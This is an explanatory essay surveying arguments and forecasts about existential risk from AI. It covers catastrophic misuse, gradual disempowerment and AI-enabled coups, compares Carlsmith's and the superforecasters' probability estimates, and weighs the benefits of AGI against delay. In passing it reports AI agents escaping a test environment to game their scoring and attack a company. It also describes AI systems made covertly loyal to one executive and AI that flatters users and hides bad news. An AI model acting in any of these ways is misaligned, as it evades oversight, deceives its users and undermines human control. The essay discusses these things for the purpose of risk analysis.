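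The American government has so far imposed few requirements on AI developers. TVW reports that President Trump has signed orders limiting state regulation of AI and has stressed the importance of beating China. His administration relies on a voluntary arrangement in which developers let intelligence agencies examine their most advanced models before release. A developer that fears losing the race can therefore withdraw if an examination threatens to delay it.

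## Risk arguments that need no machine with wrong goals

If engineers learned to build AI that always did what its operators wanted, Carlsmith's, Bensinger's and MIRI's arguments would fail, because no machine would try to take power from the people in charge of it. The stakes would still be very high, because some people might use obedient machines to do enormous harm, and others might gradually lose their influence as their work was no longer needed.

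### Ten arguments in one list

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's long-term effects, wrote *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. Each argument depends on a step that a critic can dispute.

| Argument | Step it depends on |
|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | People will fail to give highly capable AI goals compatible with human welfare |
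| Second species | Humans dominate other animals because of superior abilities, so a more able "species" would dominate humans |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better |
| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make meaningful choices |
| Human non-alignment | People with far more power would choose futures that most others would find catastrophic |
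| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the development of dangerous technologies and give more people access to them |
| Powerful black boxes | Systems that nobody understands will have unwanted effects on a catastrophic scale |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that leaves everyone worse off |
| Large impacts | Anything with very large effects is more likely to bring very large risks |
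| Expert opinion | The experts who see a substantial chance of catastrophe are good judges of it |

Of the ten arguments, only the one about competent non-aligned agents explicitly assumes that machines have wrong goals, though the second species argument is hard to accept without that assumption, since an obedient species would not be a rival. AI Impacts cautions that the arguments often describe the same catastrophe in different terms, so they are not ten separate dangers. They also vary in quality. The argument from large impacts seems to prove too much, because continuing to produce electricity also has enormous effects compared with stopping, and nobody considers electricity production an existential risk.

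In 2025 other researchers worked out three of these ideas in much more detail: catastrophic tools, loss of control without a takeover, and the abuse of AI by people who already have power.

### Cheap means of mass destruction

The physicist Michael Nielsen develops the argument from catastrophic tools in *ASI existential risk* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He thinks people argue too much about whether machines will escape control. The deeper problem, in his view, is how much destructive power the machines will provide, whoever ends up using it. In outline, he argues that:

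1. There may be some cheap, easily made technology that could kill most of humanity.
2. Superintelligent AI would speed up science, so it might soon uncover something that people would have taken centuries to find, or would never have found.
3. It would also act as a team of expert advisers, so using the technology would take far less skill and money.
4. Some people would want to use it, or to threaten others with it.
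5. Making AI obedient would not stop them, because somebody would build or adapt a system that obeyed them.

Premise 1 is what Bostrom called the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nielsen admits that nobody yet knows of such a technology. He still worries, because a deep discovery can rarely be limited to good uses. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to much of modern medicine and electronics, and also helped lead to nuclear weapons. In support of premise 4, he describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried in the 1990s to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. The cult killed dozens of people and might have killed far more with better advice.

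Premise 5 is what separates Nielsen from people who put their hopes in alignment. Several companies train their AI to refuse dangerous requests. But Nielsen expects armed forces and some independent developers to reject such limits, and he points out that other people can remove them.

Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that people have usually let inventors go ahead and dealt with problems as they appeared, as governments did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Asbestos and leaded petrol did great harm before institutions acted, but institutions coped well with thousands of other innovations, and in future the police and regulators would have AI to help them. Nielsen answers that this works only if dangers grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up. He also thinks a weapon may be much harder to defend against than to build. New weapons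 can surprise even experts. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Leahy was wrong, but governments then kept nuclear weapons in few hands for decades, largely because the weapons require scarce materials and large factories. Nielsen's imagined technology would require neither. Nielsen's answer is therefore convincing if premise 1 is true, but much weaker if every weapon of this kind turns out to be hard to make.

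In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives some reason to think such attacks are difficult to carry out. An attacker has to obtain materials, then make and spread a weapon without anyone noticing. These attacks are very rare, while cyberattacks, which need only a computer, happen all the time. Barak still does not expect AI companies to be able to withhold dangerous advice forever. He sees their restrictions as a way to gain time to build better physical defences.

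### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe with no villain and no sudden seizure of power. They make six claims, in substance:

1. The economy, culture and the state broadly serve people's interests today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, and partly because none of them can function without human work and thought.
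3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people will lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where the economy, culture or the state already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Each affects the others, so a failure in one will spread.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will permanently lose the ability to shape their future, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

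In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and about 70% is consumer spending. Companies need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what companies produce. They would also lose the power to strike.

Oil-rich countries suggest how governments might treat citizens they depend on less. A state that lives on oil revenue relies less on taxing its citizens, so it can more easily ignore them. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but he would not need them if machines could do their jobs.

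The claim about culture is that ideologies that ruin their followers have tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology no matter how many people it harmed.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that repairing one part of society may weaken another. Suppose a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income. People could buy food, but they would depend entirely on a government that no longer needed them. This loss of influence could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose customers to one that does not.

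Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts that wages may disappear, but he argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people as a whole would keep their economic power. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and obedient AI could invest it well for them. The heads of governments and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and these leaders would be few enough to agree on a response. Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of the disempowerment argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a small elite in charge. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

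One can reply that owning something in name is different from controlling it. The British government still collects taxes in the King's name, but he does not decide how to spend them. Leaders who left every decision to AI might also become figureheads. But the history of the monarchy also gives Davidson some support, because English kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his, and Parliament had him executed.

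Davidson also builds a version he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, hundreds of companies compete to sell AI that flatters its users and plays down bad news, and people who prefer to hear the truth become a shrinking minority. People then hand over more and more resources to systems that do nothing of value with them. These systems don't seek power, but even this version requires their goals to be mildly misaligned.

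Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would put up with such a decline. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down, such as organised opposition. They do argue that opposition would be weak, because strikes and protests achieve little once employers and governments can manage without the protesters. But many people would probably object earlier, while they still had leverage. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but it isn't very reassuring, because Jedlička thinks that some of the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself.

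### A few people with obedient machines

An elite might also take power on purpose. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the case in roughly these steps:

1. Anyone who wants to seize a country today, or to keep control of one, needs many other people to cooperate, and they can refuse.
2. AI will become able to replace those people, including soldiers and officials.
3. A few people, such as the head of a government or of an AI company, could gain control of enough of this AI.
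4. They could then seize power with almost no human support.
5. They could keep it indefinitely, because AI could replace striking workers and even the coup's own supporters.

Premise 3 could come true in several ways. A president might insist that the army's robots put his orders first. A chief executive might secretly tell the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of systems loyal to him, and each generation could pass that loyalty on until loyal systems were running military equipment. Or a handful of officials might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to hack into weapons that others control. Such plotters might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when their leaders could keep other forces from intervening.

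The obvious objection is that governments will not give AI control of an army without safeguards. They could train military AI to obey the law, have outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and buy it from several suppliers so that no one person controls it all. Forethought itself thinks such measures could make the risk very low.

The people most able to remove the safeguards are the ones the safeguards should restrain. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, warns that leaders might drop rules that became inconvenient. Rivalry with another country could also lead an army to deploy robots in a hurry. In one of Forethought's examples, the army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first.

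Premise 5 is the most speculative. Past dictators have eventually died or lost the support they relied on. AI would make that support less necessary and could keep pursuing a dictator's aims far into the future. But other countries could still resist, unless the coup took place in a country far ahead of the rest.

### What remains if the machines are harmless

Showing that machines will not have bad goals, or will not seek power, would refute Carlsmith's argument but not Nielsen's or Forethought's, which describe other routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough. The gradual disempowerment argument also remains, though it is weaker for the reasons Davidson gives. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* adds that even if developers could choose each system's goals, different developers would choose different ones, and the safer systems might lose out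 to the rest.

All these arguments do require AI to become extremely capable. Good evidence that it never will would damage every one of them.

Some of the remaining routes also lead to harm less severe than extinction. Nielsen uses "existential risk" loosely, to include disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people but leave survivors to rebuild. Most people might survive a coup, and the coup would not count as an existential catastrophe if the regime fell after a generation. In the milder form of gradual disempowerment, people might be richer than they are today. Kulveit and colleagues still regard this outcome as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most of the world's resources towards its own ends.

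A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong summary of Forethought's report, concluded from this difference that a human coup could reduce the expected loss of future value. Suppose a takeover by machines would destroy all the value of the future, and a takeover by people would destroy a tenth of it. If machines had a 30% chance of taking over, a human coup that ruled this out would cut the expected loss from 30% to 10%. Another reader replied that a human coup would succeed mainly where the machines were already obedient, since disobedient ones could keep the power for themselves. The coup would then mostly replace futures in which nobody took over, and would do little to prevent a machine takeover.

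### Remedies that work against each other

If a company lets only a few trusted organisations use its best AI, fewer people can misuse it, but those organisations gain an advantage over everyone else. Releasing it widely spreads the advantage and makes misuse easier. Barak calls this a choice between control and distribution, and thinks neither extreme is likely to end well.

Forethought wants AI companies to share their capabilities with several independent parties, and governments to avoid a single central project unless they need one to reduce other risks. Nielsen's argument is a reason to choose those parties carefully. Sharing capabilities and limiting who gets them are partly compatible, because a parliament or a court can have access to powerful AI without everyone having it.

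Barak groups the ways AI could go very badly over roughly the next decade into misuse, loss of control to machines, concentration of power among a few people, and a shift of world power towards authoritarian countries. He adds a fifth category, a "hot mess", in which several smaller problems combine. He expects things to go well overall, but thinks a hot mess is the most likely form of failure.

In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and terrorists then use it in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and restricts new models to the laboratories and national security. China begins its own secret programme, each country fears what the other is hiding, and eventually one of them is tempted to strike first. The restriction would make another terrorist attack harder, but it also helps to start a war.

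Forethought recommends training AI to refuse to help with a coup. Barak wants AI to have good character, but he thinks it would be hopeless to rely on that to stop people from seizing power. He argues that an AI system in a secret military facility would know too little about the outside world to tell whether its orders were part of a plot, and he does not want machines deciding when to defy a government or leak its secrets. He would rather give legislatures, courts and journalists powerful AI to keep watch on those in power.

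Barak also wants companies to keep releasing their best models to the public, with close monitoring. He argues that if a system is reliable enough for national security, developers should be able to make it safe enough for everyone else. This argument is less convincing, because a public system has to withstand attempts at misuse by a billion people. Barak acknowledges the difference, but replies that failures in secret settings are more likely to go unnoticed.

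Nielsen even objects to much of the work on alignment. He points out that training models on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become very popular, which helped set off the race to build more powerful AI. But Barak lists better alignment among the few measures that would help in most of his scenarios, since people need AI they can trust to monitor other AI. Nielsen's complaint is fair about work that mainly makes a product more appealing, though it applies less easily to checking models for hidden loyalties, which would do little to attract customers and could prevent a coup.

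## Turning the premises into a probability

Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of his six premises and multiplied them to get about 5%. Superforecasters who considered the same premises gave a far lower estimate. Others start from what must go right for humanity to survive and conclude that ruin is more than 90% likely.

### Two sets of figures

Carlsmith published his figures in April 2021. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of superforecasters to review his report and give their own figures. They worked alone at first, then challenged one another as a team, and last revised their answers in May 2023. The table shows the median of their final answers. Each running total is the chance that a premise and all those before it are true.

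| Premise, in brief | Carlsmith | His running total | Superforecasters | Their running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Nearly everyone loses power for good | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
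| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith found premise 3 hard to judge, because a safe system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets. He gave premise 5 only 40% because $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than the loss of all human control. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

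The superforecasters gave a 42% chance that the first three premises were all true, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They made their estimates two years after his, following rapid progress in AI and the release of ChatGPT, which may explain much of the difference.

The running totals are close again by premise 4. Carlsmith's figures imply a 14% chance that misaligned machines do more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070, and the superforecasters' figures imply 10%. Both saw a serious risk of such a failure, but they disagreed about whether it would grow until people lost control altogether. Carlsmith thought this 40% likely and the superforecasters 5%, which makes the superforecasters' total an eighth of what it would be with Carlsmith's 40%. Their figures fit the view that people would have many chances to step in and would take at least one.

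They also gave premise 6 a much lower figure. Carlsmith saw little reason to defer to them here, because this premise is largely a question of values. That seems right, since a good record of predicting elections does not make someone a better judge of what is valuable. But even without premise 6, the estimates differ tenfold, at 5.4% and 0.5%.

Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the six premises gives 0.2%, but when asked directly for the chance that all six were true, they gave about 1%. Part of this gap may arise because multiplying medians can give a lower figure than taking the median of each forecaster's own product. Suppose three forecasters consider an argument with two premises. Anna gives them 90% and 10%, Ben gives them 10% and 90%, and Carla gives them 10% each. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the forecasters' own products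 are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

The 2070 deadline also affects the estimate. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a 2.4% chance of catastrophe by that route, more than ten times the product of their medians. Some of their optimism was therefore about how soon a catastrophe could happen.

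### The multiple-stage fallacy

The superforecasters' low product may also come from a mistake that Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone making this mistake breaks an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a number that is much too small.

This can happen because people don't assume that the earlier steps have taken place. Premise 5 applies to a world in which machines have already done enormous damage. In that world, safety tests have probably failed and developers have missed or ignored warnings, so people there may be bad at dealing with such machines. A reader who pictures today's world instead may put the chance of disempowerment too low.

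Dependence between premises can greatly change the probability that all of them hold. Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers' tests miss a dangerous system, and a 50% chance that governments fail to respond well. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of both is 25%. Now suppose both depend on how competent people are, so that governments fail 90% of the time when the tests have failed, and only 10% of the time when they have worked. Each failure still has a 50% chance on its own, but the chance of both is now 50% × 90%, or 45%.

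Carlsmith asks for the probability of each premise given the earlier ones, so his method accounts for correlation between premises if readers follow it properly. But readers may be reluctant to give probabilities near 0% or 100%. If all six premises were practically certain and a cautious reader gave each 90%, the combined probability would be 53%. If Carlsmith had split every premise in two and the reader gave each of the twelve 90%, it would be 28%.

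To guard against this, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He also wrote "we'll be fine" versions, which implied a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. He did not think these checks helped much, because he was already used to thinking with the original six premises.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities compounds small differences in them. Carlsmith's total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high probabilities, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two because power-seeking machines could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises were false.

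The fallacy probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. Good Judgment described the problem to them in its questionnaire and asked whether it affected their answers. And their direct estimate was 1%, only a fifth of his original total.

### When survival needs many things to go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares, posting as So8res, thinks ruin is more than 90% likely within our lifetimes because survival requires many conditions to hold. A leading laboratory needs enough time to make its system safe before a less careful rival catches up. Researchers have to foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and staff must not leak methods to reckless competitors. If there were ten such conditions, each independent and 80%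 likely to be met, the chance of meeting them all would be about 11%.

Soares admits that the conditions are correlated, so survival is more likely than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests. In the example of the tests and the governments, if people survive only when both work, the chance of survival is 25% if the two are independent and 45% if they are correlated. Ignoring correlation therefore understates the chance of disaster in Carlsmith's framing and the chance of survival in Soares's. Some of Soares's conditions can also make up for one another. For example, a very good technical solution might work even in a badly run laboratory.

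He remains pessimistic because he thinks the conditions all depend on general human competence, which he considers low. He accepts that no list of problems, however long, can push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. If there is a 20% chance that people will prove competent enough to meet every condition, survival is at least 20% likely.

His main evidence is the American government's response to COVID-19, including its ban on private testing. That is fair evidence of incompetence, but scientists also produced effective vaccines within a year. Soares also thought it wishful to expect that a warning from AI would wake people up. The pauses of 2026 are modest evidence against him, since companies did stop work after some of their systems escaped.

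A commenter called titotal pointed out a more basic problem with Soares's argument, that it assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. This is close to the step on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most. Bensinger replied that human reasoning is so limited that machines should easily surpass it. That may be true, but greater reasoning ability doesn't by itself explain how a particular machine would overcome everyone who tried to stop it.

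### Eight weeks of discussion

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. They all spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls.

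| Median for each group | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100: first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100: final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
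| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two sides hardly moved towards each other, and many of those who changed their forecasts did not credit the discussion. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the disagreement. They also agreed that very capable machines would probably arrive this century. They even gave similar odds of severe harm over the next thousand years, though this included large falls in population and widespread misery as well as extinction.

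They disagreed much more about speed. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that other species have often gone extinct after a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

The institute then looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar organisation that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Learning whether this had happened would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

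The sceptics said they would respond more to real demonstrations than to theory, and something close to a real demonstration has since happened. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test scored them and how to outwit it. This shows that AI agents can cause trouble together outside a test, but not that they can survive for long when people try to remove them.

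One reader of the results argued that an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough. This is a fair challenge to the concerned group, particularly as the sceptics put in more time. But the superforecasters earned their records on short-term questions, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to events decades away.

Later evidence supports the institute's account of what divides the two sides. The newest version of *Why They Disagree* uses language models to analyse arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, roughly two-thirds of the basic disagreements were about forecasts or cause and effect, 19% were about present facts, and 11% were about values. Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, but the pattern suggests that agreement on what today's AI can do would not settle the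 argument.

### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts has carried out the largest surveys of AI researchers. It asks them how likely future advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Among the 1,321 who received and answered this version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

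The newest results come from December 2024, and AI Impacts published them in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts combined 1,489 people's answers to three versions of the question. Of these people, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

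The median doubled but the mean rose by only about two percentage points, so opinion may have shifted less than the median suggests. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers.

These researchers answered long before the incidents of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a smaller survey of 103 researchers, which the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. About 30% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Yet almost half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. The sample is too small to reveal a trend, but it shows that people can worry about AI and still expect it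 to turn out well.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Only about a tenth of the nearly 20,000 people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about how far the field can go. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is an extreme case of selection. It put a similar question to people attending an event at Harvard, and their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

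Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not all researchers accept. He also doubts that most respondents analysed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a researcher who took part and regretted it, objects that the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

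Respondents did not have to assume that such machines will exist to answer the extinction question quoted above, so that part of Dietterich's complaint does not apply. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to dismiss. In the latest survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. The two events are very similar, yet the answers are 56 years apart. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, replies that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers think there is an existential risk. That is reasonable, but their opinions are better evidence of how many researchers are worried than of how large the risk is.

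Survey results also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The study's examples of catastrophe include a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than the roughly $160 billion that Hurricane Katrina cost, by Carlsmith's figures. Its results therefore aren't directly comparable with AI Impacts', though they sound far worse.

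### Whether sceptics know the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Some saw AI as a tool that people could switch off and that would have no goals of its own, while others saw it as an agent that might come to protect itself and escape control. Although 43% of the experts agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them.

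Many respondents did not know the standard arguments. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The evidence for that suggestion is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. About a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, many of them from one fellowship, who would probably both know the term and be worried.

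Field also gave each expert a short passage to read, such as Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and no passage had a clearly different effect from the others. One short reading is a poor test of whether ignorance explains scepticism, but the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and did not change their minds either.

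### Showing the public an argument

Members of the public seem to change their estimates more easily, though not always in the expected direction. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll in which Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument for the danger, and then gave a new estimate.

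In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. In the main round, which had 500 participants and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. Estimates in that round rose by about 1.3 percentage points on average. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments explain the difference between the rounds. They probably had some effect, but a sample of 40 is too small to measure it well.

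Other results suggest that many of the answers meant little. AI Impacts included a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the 11 arguments, although it did little to raise their estimates of the danger. Participants also gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons, which included ranges such as "under 1%", than when they used a slider or typed a number.

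Public opinion can look very different when people answer in words rather than numbers. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of 1,770 American adults told the polling company YouGov in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In AI Impacts' poll, the median estimate was only 11%, even though it also counted disempowerment. The polls used different samples and questions, but some people may also call an outcome "somewhat likely" when they think its probability is well below 50%.

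### How much weight the numbers can bear

In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The remarks are compatible because, with no past cases to count, his 10% can only reflect how worried he is after considering the arguments.

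When several sources give the same number, they may have copied it from one another. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. The 10% figure matches the median in the newest survey of researchers, but Kauk warns that the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published polls of experts. People also influence one another, and Carlsmith admits that most of the people he talks to most about AI risk are already concerned about it.

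The surveys are still good evidence against the claim that only a few eccentrics take the danger seriously. About 760 of the published researchers who answered AI Impacts' latest survey gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Even if nobody else AI Impacts contacted agreed, they would be nearly 4% of everyone contacted, and the real share is probably higher.

The outcome in 2070 may not settle which forecasts were better. Carlsmith's original estimate gives a 95% chance of no catastrophe by then, and the superforecasters' direct estimate gives 99%, so if none occurs, the result will favour the superforecasters only very slightly. A trillion-dollar failure caused by power-seeking machines would be a much better test, because Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree strongly about what would happen next.

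## Weighing the benefits against a permanent loss

People can't decide whether to build AGI from the probability of catastrophe alone. They also have to compare what they would gain if it went well with what they would lose if it went badly. It would be absurd to accept a 10% chance of death for a haircut, but someone with a fatal illness might gladly accept it for a cure.

People who put the risk first seldom deny that the gains could be enormous. They argue that humanity can usually get those gains later, whereas extinction is permanent. This is a strong reason for care, but it treats humanity as a single long-lived person, when many people would die during the delay.

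### What success might bring

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a well-aligned superintelligence to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Doctors might, for example, regrow the brain cells that a patient had lost to Alzheimer's disease. He also thinks it could help governments avoid wars and counter new biological weapons, which would make other existential catastrophes less likely. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written of fitting a century of scientific progress into a decade, according to Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*

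AGI might also make people much richer. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which makes people a little over twice as rich after 40 years. The economist Charles Jones considers a case in which AI raises growth to 10% a year, which would make people about 55 times as rich over the same period.

These are hopes, and some would take time even if AGI worked perfectly, because new medicines need trials and factories need building.

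### Building now or never

Let B be how much better off people would be with a successful AGI than with no AGI, and L how much worse off they would be after a catastrophe than with no AGI. If p is the probability of catastrophe, building AGI has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pL compared with never building it. That is above zero when:

p < B/(B + L)

If the possible gain and loss are equal, building AGI is better than never building it as long as the risk of the loss is below 50%. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the risk has to be below 1%.

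Bostrom applies this rule to people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If AGI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. That is a gain of 1,360 years against a possible loss of 40, so building AGI increases life expectancy unless the risk of extinction is above 97%. If AGI added only 20 years to each life, the threshold would be 20/60, or 33%.

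These limits are so high because a person can lose at most the years they would otherwise have had, while the possible gain is huge. But most people value the years they already expect more than extra ones later. Bostrom admits that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, even with $10,000 added to the prize. Many also care about what happens after their own deaths, which makes extinction a much greater loss to them than the loss of their own remaining 40 years.

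Hardly anyone wants to limit the choice to building superintelligence today or never building it. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want it eventually, though only after a very long delay.

### When a year's delay pays

The practical choice is usually whether to wait. A year's delay is worth it if:

Δp × (B + L) > b

Here Δp is how much the delay reduces the probability of catastrophe, and b is the benefit people can expect to miss during that year. The formula includes B as well as L because in a catastrophe people would lose both the future they would have had without AGI and everything a later AGI would have added. Large benefits are therefore a reason for care as well as speed, since people would miss more by waiting but also lose more in a catastrophe.

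If we count only the eight billion people now alive, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. About 62 million people die each year. If AGI would have prevented all these deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk by at least 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If AGI would have prevented half of them, 0.4 points would be enough.

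Counting lives assumes that the people who die each year have as much to gain as everyone else, which is roughly true if AGI can make old people young. If it could only give each of them another ten years, the delay would lose 620 million years of life. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 3.2 billion years (40 years for each of 80 million people), so a cut of 0.2 points would justify the delay.

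Nobody knows how much safer a year's work would make AGI, but the answer probably depends on how dangerous AGI is to begin with. If the risk is 20% and researchers can remove a tenth of it in a year, they reduce it by two percentage points, which is easily enough to justify a year's delay. If the risk is 1%, the same rate of progress reduces it by only 0.1 points, which is too little in any of these examples. Someone as optimistic as the superforecasters could therefore reasonably object to a delay that Carlsmith would welcome.

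### Ten million years for one percentage point

The calculation is very different if people who do not yet exist count as much as people who do. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with an argument for settling space quickly. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has around 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay in settling it would then mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

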